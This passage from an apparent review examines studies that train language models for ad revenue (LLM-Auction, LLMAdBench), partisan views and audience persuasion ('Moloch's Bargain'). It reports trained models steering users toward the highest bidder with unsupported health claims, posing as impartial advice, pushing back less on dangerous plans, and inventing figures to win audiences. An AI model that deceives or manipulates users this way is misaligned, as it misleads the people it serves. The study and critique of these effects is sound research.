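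Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current model answers the training questions, and simulated users decide which ads to click on.
2. A small network learns from these decisions to predict clicks, using the question, the full answer, the user and the ad.
3. The model writes five new answers to each question, with new random bids between 1 and 100, and the reward formula scores them.
4. DPO treats the highest-scoring answer as chosen and every answer more than 10 points below it as rejected.

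Repeating the loop keeps the click predictor up to date as the model's answers change. It also weakens the KL penalty, because each round of DPO uses the previous round's model as its reference. The penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but the model can still move a long way from the original over several rounds.

The simulated users were another copy of the same Qwen model. On 3,000 test questions, the trained model earned far more than the alternatives:

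| Method | Revenue per question | CTR | Ads per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.37 | 44% | 4.42 |
| RAG-Auction | 82.15 | 44% | 2.98 |
| MOSAIC | 106.56 | 55% | 3.33 |
| LLM-Auction | 170.86 | 76% | 2.44 |

RAG-Auction chooses the ads before the model writes its answer. MOSAIC, the closest rival, generates several answers to the user's question and uses an auction to choose among them. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt both methods for the comparison and gave MOSAIC the same reward as their own model. LLM-Auction earned 60% more than MOSAIC with fewer ads. It also takes less computation because it writes only one answer.

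These revenue figures are a poor guide to what a real service would earn. The simulated users clicked on 44% of the untrained model's ads, whereas people on Facebook click on about 3%. They were also told that they were more likely to click on an ad that blended into the answer, so the experiment rewarded blending in by design. Their decisions matched human ones well above chance, but in a check on 703 ads they still disagreed with the majority of three human annotators 24.7% of the time.

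The bids are also unrealistic because they didn't change in response to the auction. Zhao and colleagues charge advertisers their full bid for each click, which gives many of them a reason to bid less than a click is worth to them, so real revenue could be lower.

### What a higher bid buys

To test whether the model responded to bids, the researchers changed one product's bid and kept everything else the same. Before training, the bid made no clear difference to clicks. After three rounds of training, higher bids consistently brought more clicks. The average price per click was 91.84, compared with 57.68 for MOSAIC. If the test bids came from the same range as the training bids, which averaged about 50, most clicks went to products with some of the highest bids.

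One published example is a question about herbal teas for middle-aged and elderly people. When the advertiser of Progesterone Tea bid 1 and the advertiser of a ginseng tea bid 41, the trained model recommended the ginseng tea. When the bid for Progesterone Tea rose to 100, the model recommended that product instead and claimed that it supports hormone regulation and blood circulation, even though the user's question and health needs had not changed.

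The mathematics of preference training predicts this response. At the optimum, the probability of an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$. Let $A_i$ be the average click rate for product $i$ across all the answers that the model might give. Raising the bid $b_i$ slightly increases the reward of each answer in proportion to $\hat f_i(y)$. Once the probabilities have been rescaled to add up to one, the change in each is

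$$\frac{\partial \pi^*(y)}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\pi^*(y)\,\big(\hat f_i(y) - A_i\big)}{\beta}$$

Answers in which the product is more likely than average to get a click become more common, and the others become rarer. Multiplying by $\hat f_i(y)$ and adding up over all answers gives

$$\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat f_i)}{\beta}$$

A variance can't be negative, so a higher bid never reduces a product's expected clicks. This assumes that the reference model ignores the bids, that the click predictions are right and that training reaches the optimum.

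The formula also implies that a bid has the most influence on questions where the model could easily have recommended either product. Suppose the headphones have a 60% chance of a click in any answer that recommends them and none in other answers. If the model recommends them half the time, the variance is 0.09. If it recommends them 2% of the time, the variance is about 0.007, so a small increase in the bid has roughly 13 times less effect. Users may also most need impartial advice on the questions where bids have the most influence.

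The model's tendency to follow bids carried over to new products. Zhao and colleagues replaced all 100 ads with unfamiliar ones and tested a version of the model without further training. It earned 169.7 per question, compared with 66.2 for the untrained model. This version was stronger than the one that earned 170.86 in the main test, and had learned directly from the simulated users' clicks instead of from predictions. It had earned 223.3 with the original ads, so it lost some of its advantage with the new ones. Still, an operator wouldn't need to retrain such a model for each new advertiser.

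The reward reflects the user's interests only through the predicted clicks and the penalty for too many ads. It has no term for whether the product is suitable or fairly priced, whether the claims about it are true, or whether the rest of the answer is good. The simulated users never buy anything, so the reward can't account for whether they would regret a purchase. In another example, a user asks for safe, natural places near Shanghai for a family to camp or hike. The trained model recommends earphones for the children, in case wind or noise distracts them in the forest.

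Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is too crude for a real product. They suggest adding measures of accuracy, trust and how clearly the answer discloses its advertising. The developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each measure relative to the bids.

### What readers prefer

A developer could instead train on readers' opinions of the ads. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected such opinions using 258 real chatbot conversations. They left the chatbot's answer unchanged and added a short, relevant ad before it, early in it, late in it or after it. A language model adjusted the ad's wording to fit each place. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions in pairs, once with a "Sponsored" label on the ad and once without. They answered six questions about each pair, giving 18,576 judgements.

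The readers found ads placed before the answer easy to notice, but disliked them. In general, more visible positions were less popular. The table gives each position's share of overall preference, estimated with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. A share of 0.25 would mean readers had no preference.

| Position of the ad | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
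| Early in the answer | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

Readers preferred an unlabelled ad late in the answer and a labelled ad after the answer. An unlabelled ad may read like part of the advice, while a label makes the interruption obvious. But these readers knew that every version contained an ad because the questions mentioned it, so the results don't show how many ordinary users would notice an unlabelled one.

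Ai and colleagues then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the judgements. The model predicts whether a reader will choose the first version, the second or a tie, and doesn't write or place ads itself. On new conversations, training raised its accuracy from 36.5% to 55.8% for unlabelled ads and from 40.3% to 50.5% for labelled ones. Among eight larger models without this training, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the best accuracy was 50.3% and 48.1%, respectively.

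The larger models were also inconsistent. Even the most stable one gave contradictory answers in about a quarter of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. Nearly all of them preferred the ad after the answer whether or not it had a label, so their choices didn't reflect the change in human preferences. This is a reason to be cautious about LLM-Auction's results, which depend on simulated clicks from a much smaller model. However, deciding whether to click an ad is a different task from comparing two positions.

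### Who benefits, and does the reader know?

| | What training rewards | Who benefits directly | Does the reader know it is advertising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | Predicted clicks, with a penalty for length | Advertisers and Meta | Yes, the text runs as an ad on Facebook |
| LLM-Auction | Predicted clicks multiplied by bids, with penalties for too many ads and format errors | The highest bidders and the platform | Partly, because only the product's name carries a mark |
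| LLMAdBench's judge | Correct predictions of readers' choices | Whoever uses the predictions | Yes, the readers knew, and half the comparisons used labels |

AdLlama's reward trains the model to make every ad more effective, and a company can't pay to make its text score higher. LLM-Auction's reward also determines which company the model promotes, based on what each one pays.

People may also click for different reasons in the two cases. A Facebook user who clicks on an ad can tell it is an ad. Someone who asks an assistant for advice may click because the recommendation sounds impartial, and training on those clicks rewards the model for sounding impartial. In LLM-Auction's test answers, symbols marked the name of each advertised product, but the sentences praising it looked like the rest of the answer.

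Training on readers' opinions wouldn't necessarily avoid this problem, because the result depends on which opinion the developer uses. When Ai and colleagues asked readers which unlabelled ad they would click on if they had to choose one, the position after the answer scored highest, at 0.325, while the position readers liked best scored 0.199. A model trained on those answers would put unlabelled ads after the answer instead of where readers preferred them. When the ads were labelled, the position after the answer came first on both questions.

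## How have language models been trained to hold political views, and how far do those views spread?

A developer can train a model to favour a political party by using articles from sympathetic magazines as examples for SFT, or by having another language model write pairs of partisan answers for preference training. Neither method requires clicks or sales figures, and researchers had used both on small budgets by 2024. Later experiments tested whether training a model only on economics would also change its answers about prisons or holidays.

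### Early demonstrations

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to each of 24 chat models, repeating each questionnaire ten times per model. On nearly every questionnaire, most of the models scored left of centre. He then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to make three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with political views he chose.

For LeftWingGPT, Rozado used articles from magazines such as *The Atlantic*, excerpts from writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and left-leaning answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. For RightWingGPT, he used *National Review*, writers such as Thomas Sowell, and right-leaning answers from the same model. Each collection had a little over 30,000 passages. He trained a third model, DepolarizingGPT, on material that was meant to combine the two sides. On the questionnaires, the first two models moved in the intended directions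 and the third scored closer to the centre. Rozado needed only OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service and two passes through the data.

He warned against concluding that companies had deliberately made their chat models lean left, because the lean could be a by-product of instructions to annotators or of prevailing cultural norms. Models that had only been pre-trained scored near the centre, but they often answered incoherently, and random answers also scored near the centre.

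*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used preference training to make language models lean right or left. The researchers collected posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with American conservatives, and from left-leaning political forums on Reddit. They used Llama3-70B, a large open model, to discard posts without a clear political message and write a question or instruction to match each remaining post. The same model then wrote one answer in line with the target ideology and one opposing it. This produced 2,800 pairs for a right-leaning model and 2,300 for a left-leaning one. The researchers ran DPO with a β of 0.1 on two smaller models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, using a single graphics card.

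One of the right-leaning pairs is about how to check sources. The chosen answer relies on think tanks that share the speaker's values and on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected answer recommends comparing several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. A pair meant to teach a political position can therefore also reward a narrower way of checking facts.

Both models moved in the intended directions, according to GPT-4's scores and the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire. GPT-4 scored the answers to five prompts, two of them identical. All were about a party, a politician or the model's own ideology, so those scores can't show whether the lean spread to other subjects.

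Agiza and colleagues also used SFT to train models directly on the social media posts. These models gave short, careless answers, while the DPO models gave fuller and better organised ones. The difference may come from the data rather than the method, because Llama3-70B wrote the answers used for DPO.

Other researchers have trained models towards finer political distinctions. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) used SFT to train three open models towards five positions, from progressive left to conservative right. They placed American politicians on this scale according to the bills they had co-sponsored, and drew on the politicians' public statements for training. Fine-tuning brought the models much closer to the assigned positions, and naming the ideology in the prompt as well added little.

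### Several parties in one model

The same tools can give one model the views of many parties. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024) used about 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament had written for smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. The prompt gives the model a party, a language and a political question. In each training pair, the chosen answer is a comment from a candidate of that party, and the rejected answer is a comment on the same question, in the same language, from another party's candidate.

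They trained Llama 3 8B with ORPO, a preference method that adds a comparison to the ordinary SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by one minus its probability, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. The first term makes the model imitate the chosen comment. The second makes that comment more likely relative to the rejected one, which matters when two parties' comments differ only in a detail. Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't use a reference model.

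Without further training, ChatGPT gave almost the same answer for every party when asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities. Its answer for the right-wing Swiss People's Party even supported tuition vouchers for low-income families. The ORPO model's answers for different parties shared about half as many words as ChatGPT's did. They were also closer to the candidates' real comments, scoring 0.64 on an automatic measure of similarity, compared with 0.38 for SFT alone and 0.24 for ChatGPT. Human annotators preferred the ORPO model's answers in about 60% of comparisons. They tended to prefer them when accuracy decided the comparison, but did so only 44% of the time when nuance decided it.

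Stammbach and colleagues also tried DPO and RLHF, but the resulting text was unsatisfactory. They hadn't tuned the settings, and they expect that other preference methods could work.

A user of such a model can see which party an answer represents and can ask for the other parties' answers. The researchers also had GPT-4o combine all the parties' answers into a single overview. However, an operator could put one party's name in a hidden system prompt and get a partisan assistant without further training.

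### From economics to other subjects

The models described so far learned from openly political text. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) instead used restrained, factually defensible answers on a single subject. The political views still spread to other subjects, which they call ideological generalisation. They used only SFT, so their results don't show whether preference training has the same effect.

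The researchers wrote 200 economics questions and prepared a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each, all in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses the economic cost of taxing capital, the left-leaning answer stresses how much capital the richest people own, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then questioned the copies on ten other subjects.

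Another copy of GPT-4.1 judged each answer on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on a prompt $p$ in category $k$ is

$$\Delta_k(p) = \bar{s}_k(p, m_{\mathrm{ft}}) - \bar{s}_k(p, m_{\mathrm{base}})$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is the average score over repeated answers, $m_{\mathrm{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $m_{\mathrm{base}}$ is GPT-4.1 before this training. A negative number is a move to the right. The breadth of the generalisation is the range of categories in which the average shift differs significantly from zero.

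| Subject of the test | Trained on right-leaning answers | Trained on left-leaning answers | Trained on balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, new questions | −0.23 | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
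| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

All three models shifted significantly on all ten other subjects. The right- and left-leaning models shifted by about 0.2 on average on these subjects, nearly as much as on economics. The same pattern appeared in questions about everyday matters such as holidays and food.

As a negative control, the researchers asked 46 questions about hobbies and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that the judge wasn't scoring apolitical answers as political. But few of these questions have a recognisably left- or right-wing answer, so the control can't measure how much neutral training would move a model's answers on political subjects.

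The balanced model is a better guide to that, and it also moved right. Its average score on economics fell from 0.54 to 0.50, the midpoint of the scale. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1's usual answers. The model may instead have learned to write balanced answers, and so moved to the middle from slightly left of it.

Two further tests did not use a judge. In the first, the models answered 159 questions by giving only the letter of either a left-leaning or a right-leaning option. The model trained on left-leaning economics chose the left option 84% of the time, the balanced model 60%, and the right-leaning model 23%.

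The second test used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The researchers measured how much closer each model's answers were to Democrats' than to Republicans'. This gap was 0.047 for the original model, 0.072 after left-leaning training and 0.008 after right-leaning training. The left- and right-leaning models differed most on guns, by 0.24 in the more recent of two surveys. They hardly differed on race, automation, misinformation or trust in science. The political views may therefore have spread less evenly across topics than the judge's scores suggest.

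### Comparing training with examples in the prompt

Training might only bring out associations that GPT-4.1 already had. To test this, Graham and colleagues used few-shot prompting, a form of prompted steering. They put five of the training questions and answers in the original model's system prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all subjects. Amplification is the amount by which the trained model's shift exceeds the prompted model's shift.

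On new economics questions, political examples in the prompt moved the model by 0.22 in either direction, almost as much as training did. On other subjects, left-leaning examples moved it by an average of 0.15, compared with 0.20 for training, and the difference was not significant in three of the ten subjects. Right-leaning examples produced almost no average shift on those subjects, compared with 0.20 for training. On criminal justice, right-leaning examples moved the model 0.11 to the left, while training on right-leaning answers moved it 0.31 to the right.

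Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as an easy way to preview the effects of training. It worked quite well for the left-leaning data, but it would not have predicted most of the right-leaning model's shift on other subjects. The prompts also contained only five examples, while the trained model was trained on 200 examples four times each, so some of the amplification may reflect the amount of data.

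### Extreme answers

The researchers wrote 85 prompts to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 to draw out extreme left-wing ones. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme). Many prompts contain an extreme claim or ask the model to argue for one, so a high score may partly reflect a tendency to go along with the user. The researchers therefore also sampled 20 answers to each of eight open questions of the form "What do you think about …?", mostly about social groups.

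| Model | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before training | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Right-leaning economics, assistant's tone | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Right-leaning taste in music | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
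| Supplement marketing | 0.28 | 0.33 | 3% |

On the leading prompts, the right-leaning economics model became more extreme in both directions. The balanced model matched the right-leaning model's score on the right-wing prompts, but their scores differed when the researchers repeated that test with more answers per prompt. Fine-tuning seems to have shifted the model's views and also made it more likely to comply with extreme requests in general.

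On open questions, which didn't invite anything extreme, the right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the balanced model gave none. The confidence interval is wide, from 7% to 48%, because there were only eight questions. Weaker resistance to extreme prompts can't explain these answers.

The music model learned from 100 short conversational answers expressing preferences, such as country music over hip-hop. Some of these answers also hinted at wider values, for example by recommending songs without "filthy" lyrics for children, so the model's results reflect more than musical taste.

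Fine-tuning hardly changed the models' general ability, as measured by GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The original model answered 94.6% of questions correctly, the right-leaning economics model 94.1% and the left-leaning one 94.5%. Only one model in the study, which was trained on false claims about food safety, had a score that changed by more than a percentage point. A developer who checked only mathematics before release would have missed the political changes.

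### Business advice and supplement sales

Graham and colleagues also used data that a company might choose for practical reasons. Training on 62 answers about pricing, investments and other business matters, written with a left or right slant, shifted the model about three-quarters as far as the academic economics answers did. Training on 50 answers in the style of a human resources consultant, emphasizing diversity and inclusion, moved the model left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did.

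Another 50 answers promoted dietary supplements. Every claim had some research behind it and every dose was within the range that studies had tested, but the answers emphasised whatever favoured the product and usually ended by offering to sell it. The researchers then tested the model on 40 prompts in which users described delusions or dangerous plans, such as giving up chemotherapy. The judge scored each answer from 0 (fully endorsed the idea) to 1 (fully pushed back). The average fell from 0.74 before training to 0.59 after.

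This matters for anyone using preference training to sell products, because the training data contained no false statements and none of those delusions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the study trained no model on the same supplement facts without the sales language. Its food-safety models come closer to such a test. A model trained on accurate advice in scientific language scored 0.82 for pushback, while one trained on the same content in the voice of a wellness magazine scored 0.58. The change of voice seems to have caused most of that difference.

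Training on text other than sales language can also lower the score. The model trained on right-leaning business advice scored 0.51, lower than the supplement model, and Graham and colleagues don't explain why. The models trained on academic economics, whether left- or right-leaning, pushed back slightly more than the original model.

### Other models and mixed data

The political effect was weaker in a second model, Google's Gemma-3 12B. When the researchers repeated the economics training on it, right-leaning answers moved the judge's average score 0.04 to the right, and left-leaning answers moved it 0.09 to the left. Balanced answers moved it 0.06 to the right, further than the right-leaning answers did, so the small rightward shift is difficult to attribute to right-leaning content. When Gemma was forced to choose between two options, the right-leaning answers caused a much larger shift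 than the balanced ones, as expected.

Developers who fine-tune a model on a narrow subject may also mix in general data. Graham and colleagues added 200 ordinary questions about programming, productivity and practical tasks to the 200 economics questions. This roughly halved the left-leaning model's average shift on the ten other subjects, but the shift remained significant on all of them. The right-leaning model's shift remained significant on only two. GPT-4.1 already leans left, which may make a shift to the right easier to dilute.

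### Style alone and neutral conversations

A smaller, informal experiment removed political content from the training data but kept a politician's style. GPT-4o mini rewrote 848 passages from an essay on evolution by the nineteenth-century naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace to sound like Donald Trump's tweets. A model rated almost all of the new passages politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After SFT on these passages, GPT-4.1's answers to the Political Compass Test became significantly more authoritarian. The shift was smaller when half the training passages kept their original wording.

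The style belonged to a very famous politician, about whom GPT-4.1 would have learned a lot in pre-training. The result therefore doesn't show that any distinctive style will change a model's politics. It also comes from a single questionnaire.

Another small experiment used DPO to train four copies of a very small Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters), one each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy was trained on about 600 preference pairs from everyday conversations scored by people in that country. The training data excluded conversations about values or controversial subjects. The four copies then answered multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys.

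The models didn't reliably adopt the opinions of their raters' countries. The American and British models matched their own country slightly better than the others, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse. All four confidence intervals included zero.

Differences in style were also slight. The American model used more colons and the British model more question marks, but a classifier identified which model wrote an answer only 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would. This result suggests that a few hundred neutral comparisons don't necessarily transmit the raters' politics. It is weak evidence about a large commercial model trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and even weaker evidence about raters chosen for their views.

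### Problems with the Political Compass Test

Rozado, PoliTune and the style experiment all relied at least partly on the Political Compass Test. The person or model taking the test chooses a level of agreement with each of 62 statements, such as one about supporting one's country whether it is right or wrong. An unpublished formula turns the answers into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10.

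Fine-tuning can change these scores even when the training text has nothing to do with politics. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarising text. They ran the test 2,693 times with different prompts and settings.

Four models and four tasks gave 16 comparisons with the original models for each type of text. The social score changed significantly in 15 of them after neutral training and in 13 after political training. The economic score changed in 11 after each type of training. The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. A person who had just read scientific summaries would presumably not change their answers about patriotism, so Kamal and colleagues doubt that the test measures a stable political view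 in a language model.

Röttger and colleagues had earlier found that models' answers changed when the test forced them to choose an option, and also when the wording changed slightly. Rozado replied that his results were fairly stable, with scores typically varying by about 8% between repeated tests, and that most of his 11 questionnaires showed the same political leaning. He agreed that forced multiple-choice answers were a more serious concern and recommended testing long, open-ended answers as well.

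A repeatable score can still be misleading. If fine-tuning on recipes moved a model one point to the right every time, that would not show that recipes contain conservative ideas. A score near the centre can also hide strong opposing views that cancel out, and so can a reward model's average lean.

The early demonstrations partly hold up against this criticism. Kamal and colleagues counted significant changes, whereas Rozado and PoliTune trained otherwise similar models on opposite data and moved them in opposite directions. Unrelated drift would be unlikely to do that repeatedly, but it does make the size of each shift uncertain. To estimate that size, researchers need a model trained in the same way on neutral text, and the balanced economics answers show how hard it is to decide what counts as neutral.

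### A new goal, a persona or a change of tone?

A broad shift in a model's answers could mean that the model has acquired a political goal, taken on the character of a certain kind of writer, or only changed its tone.

Tone clearly has an effect. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in the usual style of a chat assistant, keeping the content the same, the average shift on other subjects fell from 0.20 to 0.13, and extreme answers to the open questions fell from 28% to 2%. But tone can't be the whole explanation, because the right- and left-leaning models still differed greatly when they could answer only with a letter.

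The second explanation is that the model has learned a persona. During pre-training, a language model learns which opinions, tastes and turns of phrase tend to occur together. An answer that criticises taxes on capital is more typical of some writers than others, and fine-tuning on many such answers could make the model continue as one of those writers would. A simplified formula for this is

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid D)$$

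where $h$ is a kind of writer, $D$ is the training data, and $y$ is an answer to the question $x$. The data changes the weight given to each kind of writer, and this affects the answers to every question, including questions on subjects that the data never mentions.

This could explain why mild answers have such a large effect. Suppose a conservative economist is 2% more likely than a centrist one to give each of the 200 economics answers. If the answers are independent, they multiply the odds that whoever wrote them is conservative rather than centrist by $1.02^{200}$, or about 52. SFT doesn't literally perform this calculation, and nobody has measured the 2%, but many weak clues can add up in a similar way.

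A model trained to sound like a snobbish lover of classical music provides some evidence for the persona explanation. Its answers moved right on personal relationships but left on the environment. If training had shifted the model along a single left–right scale, both would have moved in the same direction, whereas a stereotypical music professor could easily hold both views. Graham and colleagues think, from reading the models' answers, that personas explain part of the spread, but they haven't yet checked whether a single identity inside the model causes it.

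Some of the spread may have an even simpler cause, the double meaning of "left" and "right". The researchers asked the models to choose between physical directions, such as left or right at a fork in the road. The original model chose right 44.5% of the time, the right-leaning economics model 49% and the left-leaning one 36%. Choices between east and west didn't change. Political views give no obvious reason to turn either way at a fork, so the double meaning probably explains this effect.

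We would expect a model with a political goal to do more to change a user's mind when it has a chance of succeeding, and to keep trying even when this conflicts with its instructions or makes its answer less accurate. None of these studies tested for that. They measured the opinions models give when asked, and a persona without any goal could give the same ones. Training a model to win votes is closer to giving it a goal, because the reward depends on what the audience does.

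## Does training a model to win customers or voters make it less truthful?

A reward based on an audience's choices is the same whether a true claim or a false one led to the sale or vote. In most experiments with simulated audiences, training on such rewards led models to make more false or unsupported claims. The largest study with real people also found that accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose, though the size of the drop varied widely with the method.

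### When a false claim pays

Suppose the sponsor's headphones run for 30 hours on one charge. A model can write a pitch that gives the true figure or one that claims 40 hours. Half of all shoppers buy after reading the honest pitch. After reading the false one, 60% of those who don't check the figure buy the headphones, but only 10% of those who do check. If a share $c$ of shoppers check, the false pitch sells better when

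$$0.6(1-c) + 0.1c > 0.5$$

This holds whenever fewer than 20% of shoppers check. If 5% check, the false pitch sells to 57.5% of shoppers. With the purchase rate as the reward and a $\beta$ of 0.1, preference training multiplies the odds of the false pitch by $\exp(0.075/0.1)$, or about 2.1. If half check, the false pitch sells to 35%, and the same training cuts its odds by almost 80%.

The check also has to come before the company records the reward. If a shopper notices a month later that the battery dies after 30 hours, the company has already counted the sale as a success, unless the reward takes returns into account.

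The training rewards persuasion, whether or not the claims are true, so an honest pitch that sold to 57.5% of shoppers would earn the same reward as a dishonest one that sold equally well. Whether the model becomes less truthful depends on which persuasive claims it happens to produce and which of them the audience can verify.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

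For each training item, a model wrote two messages, reasoning before each. GPT-4o mini then played 20 characters, who read both messages, commented on them and chose one. The two characters that El and Zou print as examples come from films: Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

The first training method was rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the message that most characters chose. The second, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the characters' comments:

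$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TFB}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RFT}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)\right]$$

Here $a$ is the source item, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two messages, and $t_i$ is the comment from character $i$. El and Zou set $\lambda$ to 1. The experiment shows the effect of imitating an audience's favourites. It does not test a full preference method such as RLHF or DPO.

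The trained models then competed against the original ones on the test items. In the table, a gain of 5 points means the simulated audience chose the trained model's message 55% of the time. GPT-4o judged whether each message misrepresented a product (for sales) or contained numbers that weren't in the source (for elections and social media).

| Task | Model | Training method | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
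|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection | +2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | +3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection | +4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
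| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | +4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection | +5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection | +2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Some of the best-known figures from this work are paired even though they come from different models or training methods. In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, and the deception figure comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, they pair a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language. The vote share figure comes from Llama with text feedback, but the other two come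 from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained 2.4 points. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain and 188.6% more disinformation, do come from the same model and method.

The "increase in sales" is also a win rate. Simulated shoppers who had to buy one of two products chose the one pitched by the trained model 56.3% of the time. Nobody measured whether a shop would sell more.

A large percentage increase can also come from a small number of cases. Misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen. If each pitch is an independent sample, a difference of six could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's social media posts with text feedback, from about 17 flagged posts to 49, is much too large to be chance. El and Zou ran the judge three times on each set of messages, which measures the judge's consistency but not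 how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

Winning an audience evidently doesn't always require a model to invent more. With text feedback, Llama's social media posts became more popular, while the number containing unsupported figures fell by 29%, from about 80 to 57. Llama had started with far more of these figures than Qwen, so it had more room to improve.

The flags don't measure quite what their names suggest. "Disinformation" covers any number that isn't in the source, so it would include a correct statistic from the model's pre-training data and miss a false claim without a number. One flagged post gave 80 deaths in a bombing where the article reported at least 78. The sales flag can also catch claims without numbers. For a watch case, the original model didn't mention the material, the model with rejection fine-tuning wrote "high-quality materials", and the one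 with text feedback described soft, flexible silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, but the harms were less consistent. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18%, while unsupported numbers in campaign speeches didn't change. On social media, unsupported numbers rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three cases.

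### Would people also prefer the trained pitches?

El and Zou tested one trained model, Llama with text feedback on the sales task, with real people. Participants compared its pitches for 49 products with the original model's and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests. That value assumes all 925 choices were independent, but 38 people made about 25 choices each, and 19 people judged each product. The test also measured only persuasion. El and Zou didn't report whether people preferred the pitches that contained false claims, and the participants had no reason to look up the products.

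When Qwen was trained for sales with rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose but the win rate hardly moved, which makes it harder to explain the false claims by their success with customers. Fine-tuning a model on its own messages might cause some of the increase, regardless of which messages the audience liked. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include one.

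### Invented evidence in court

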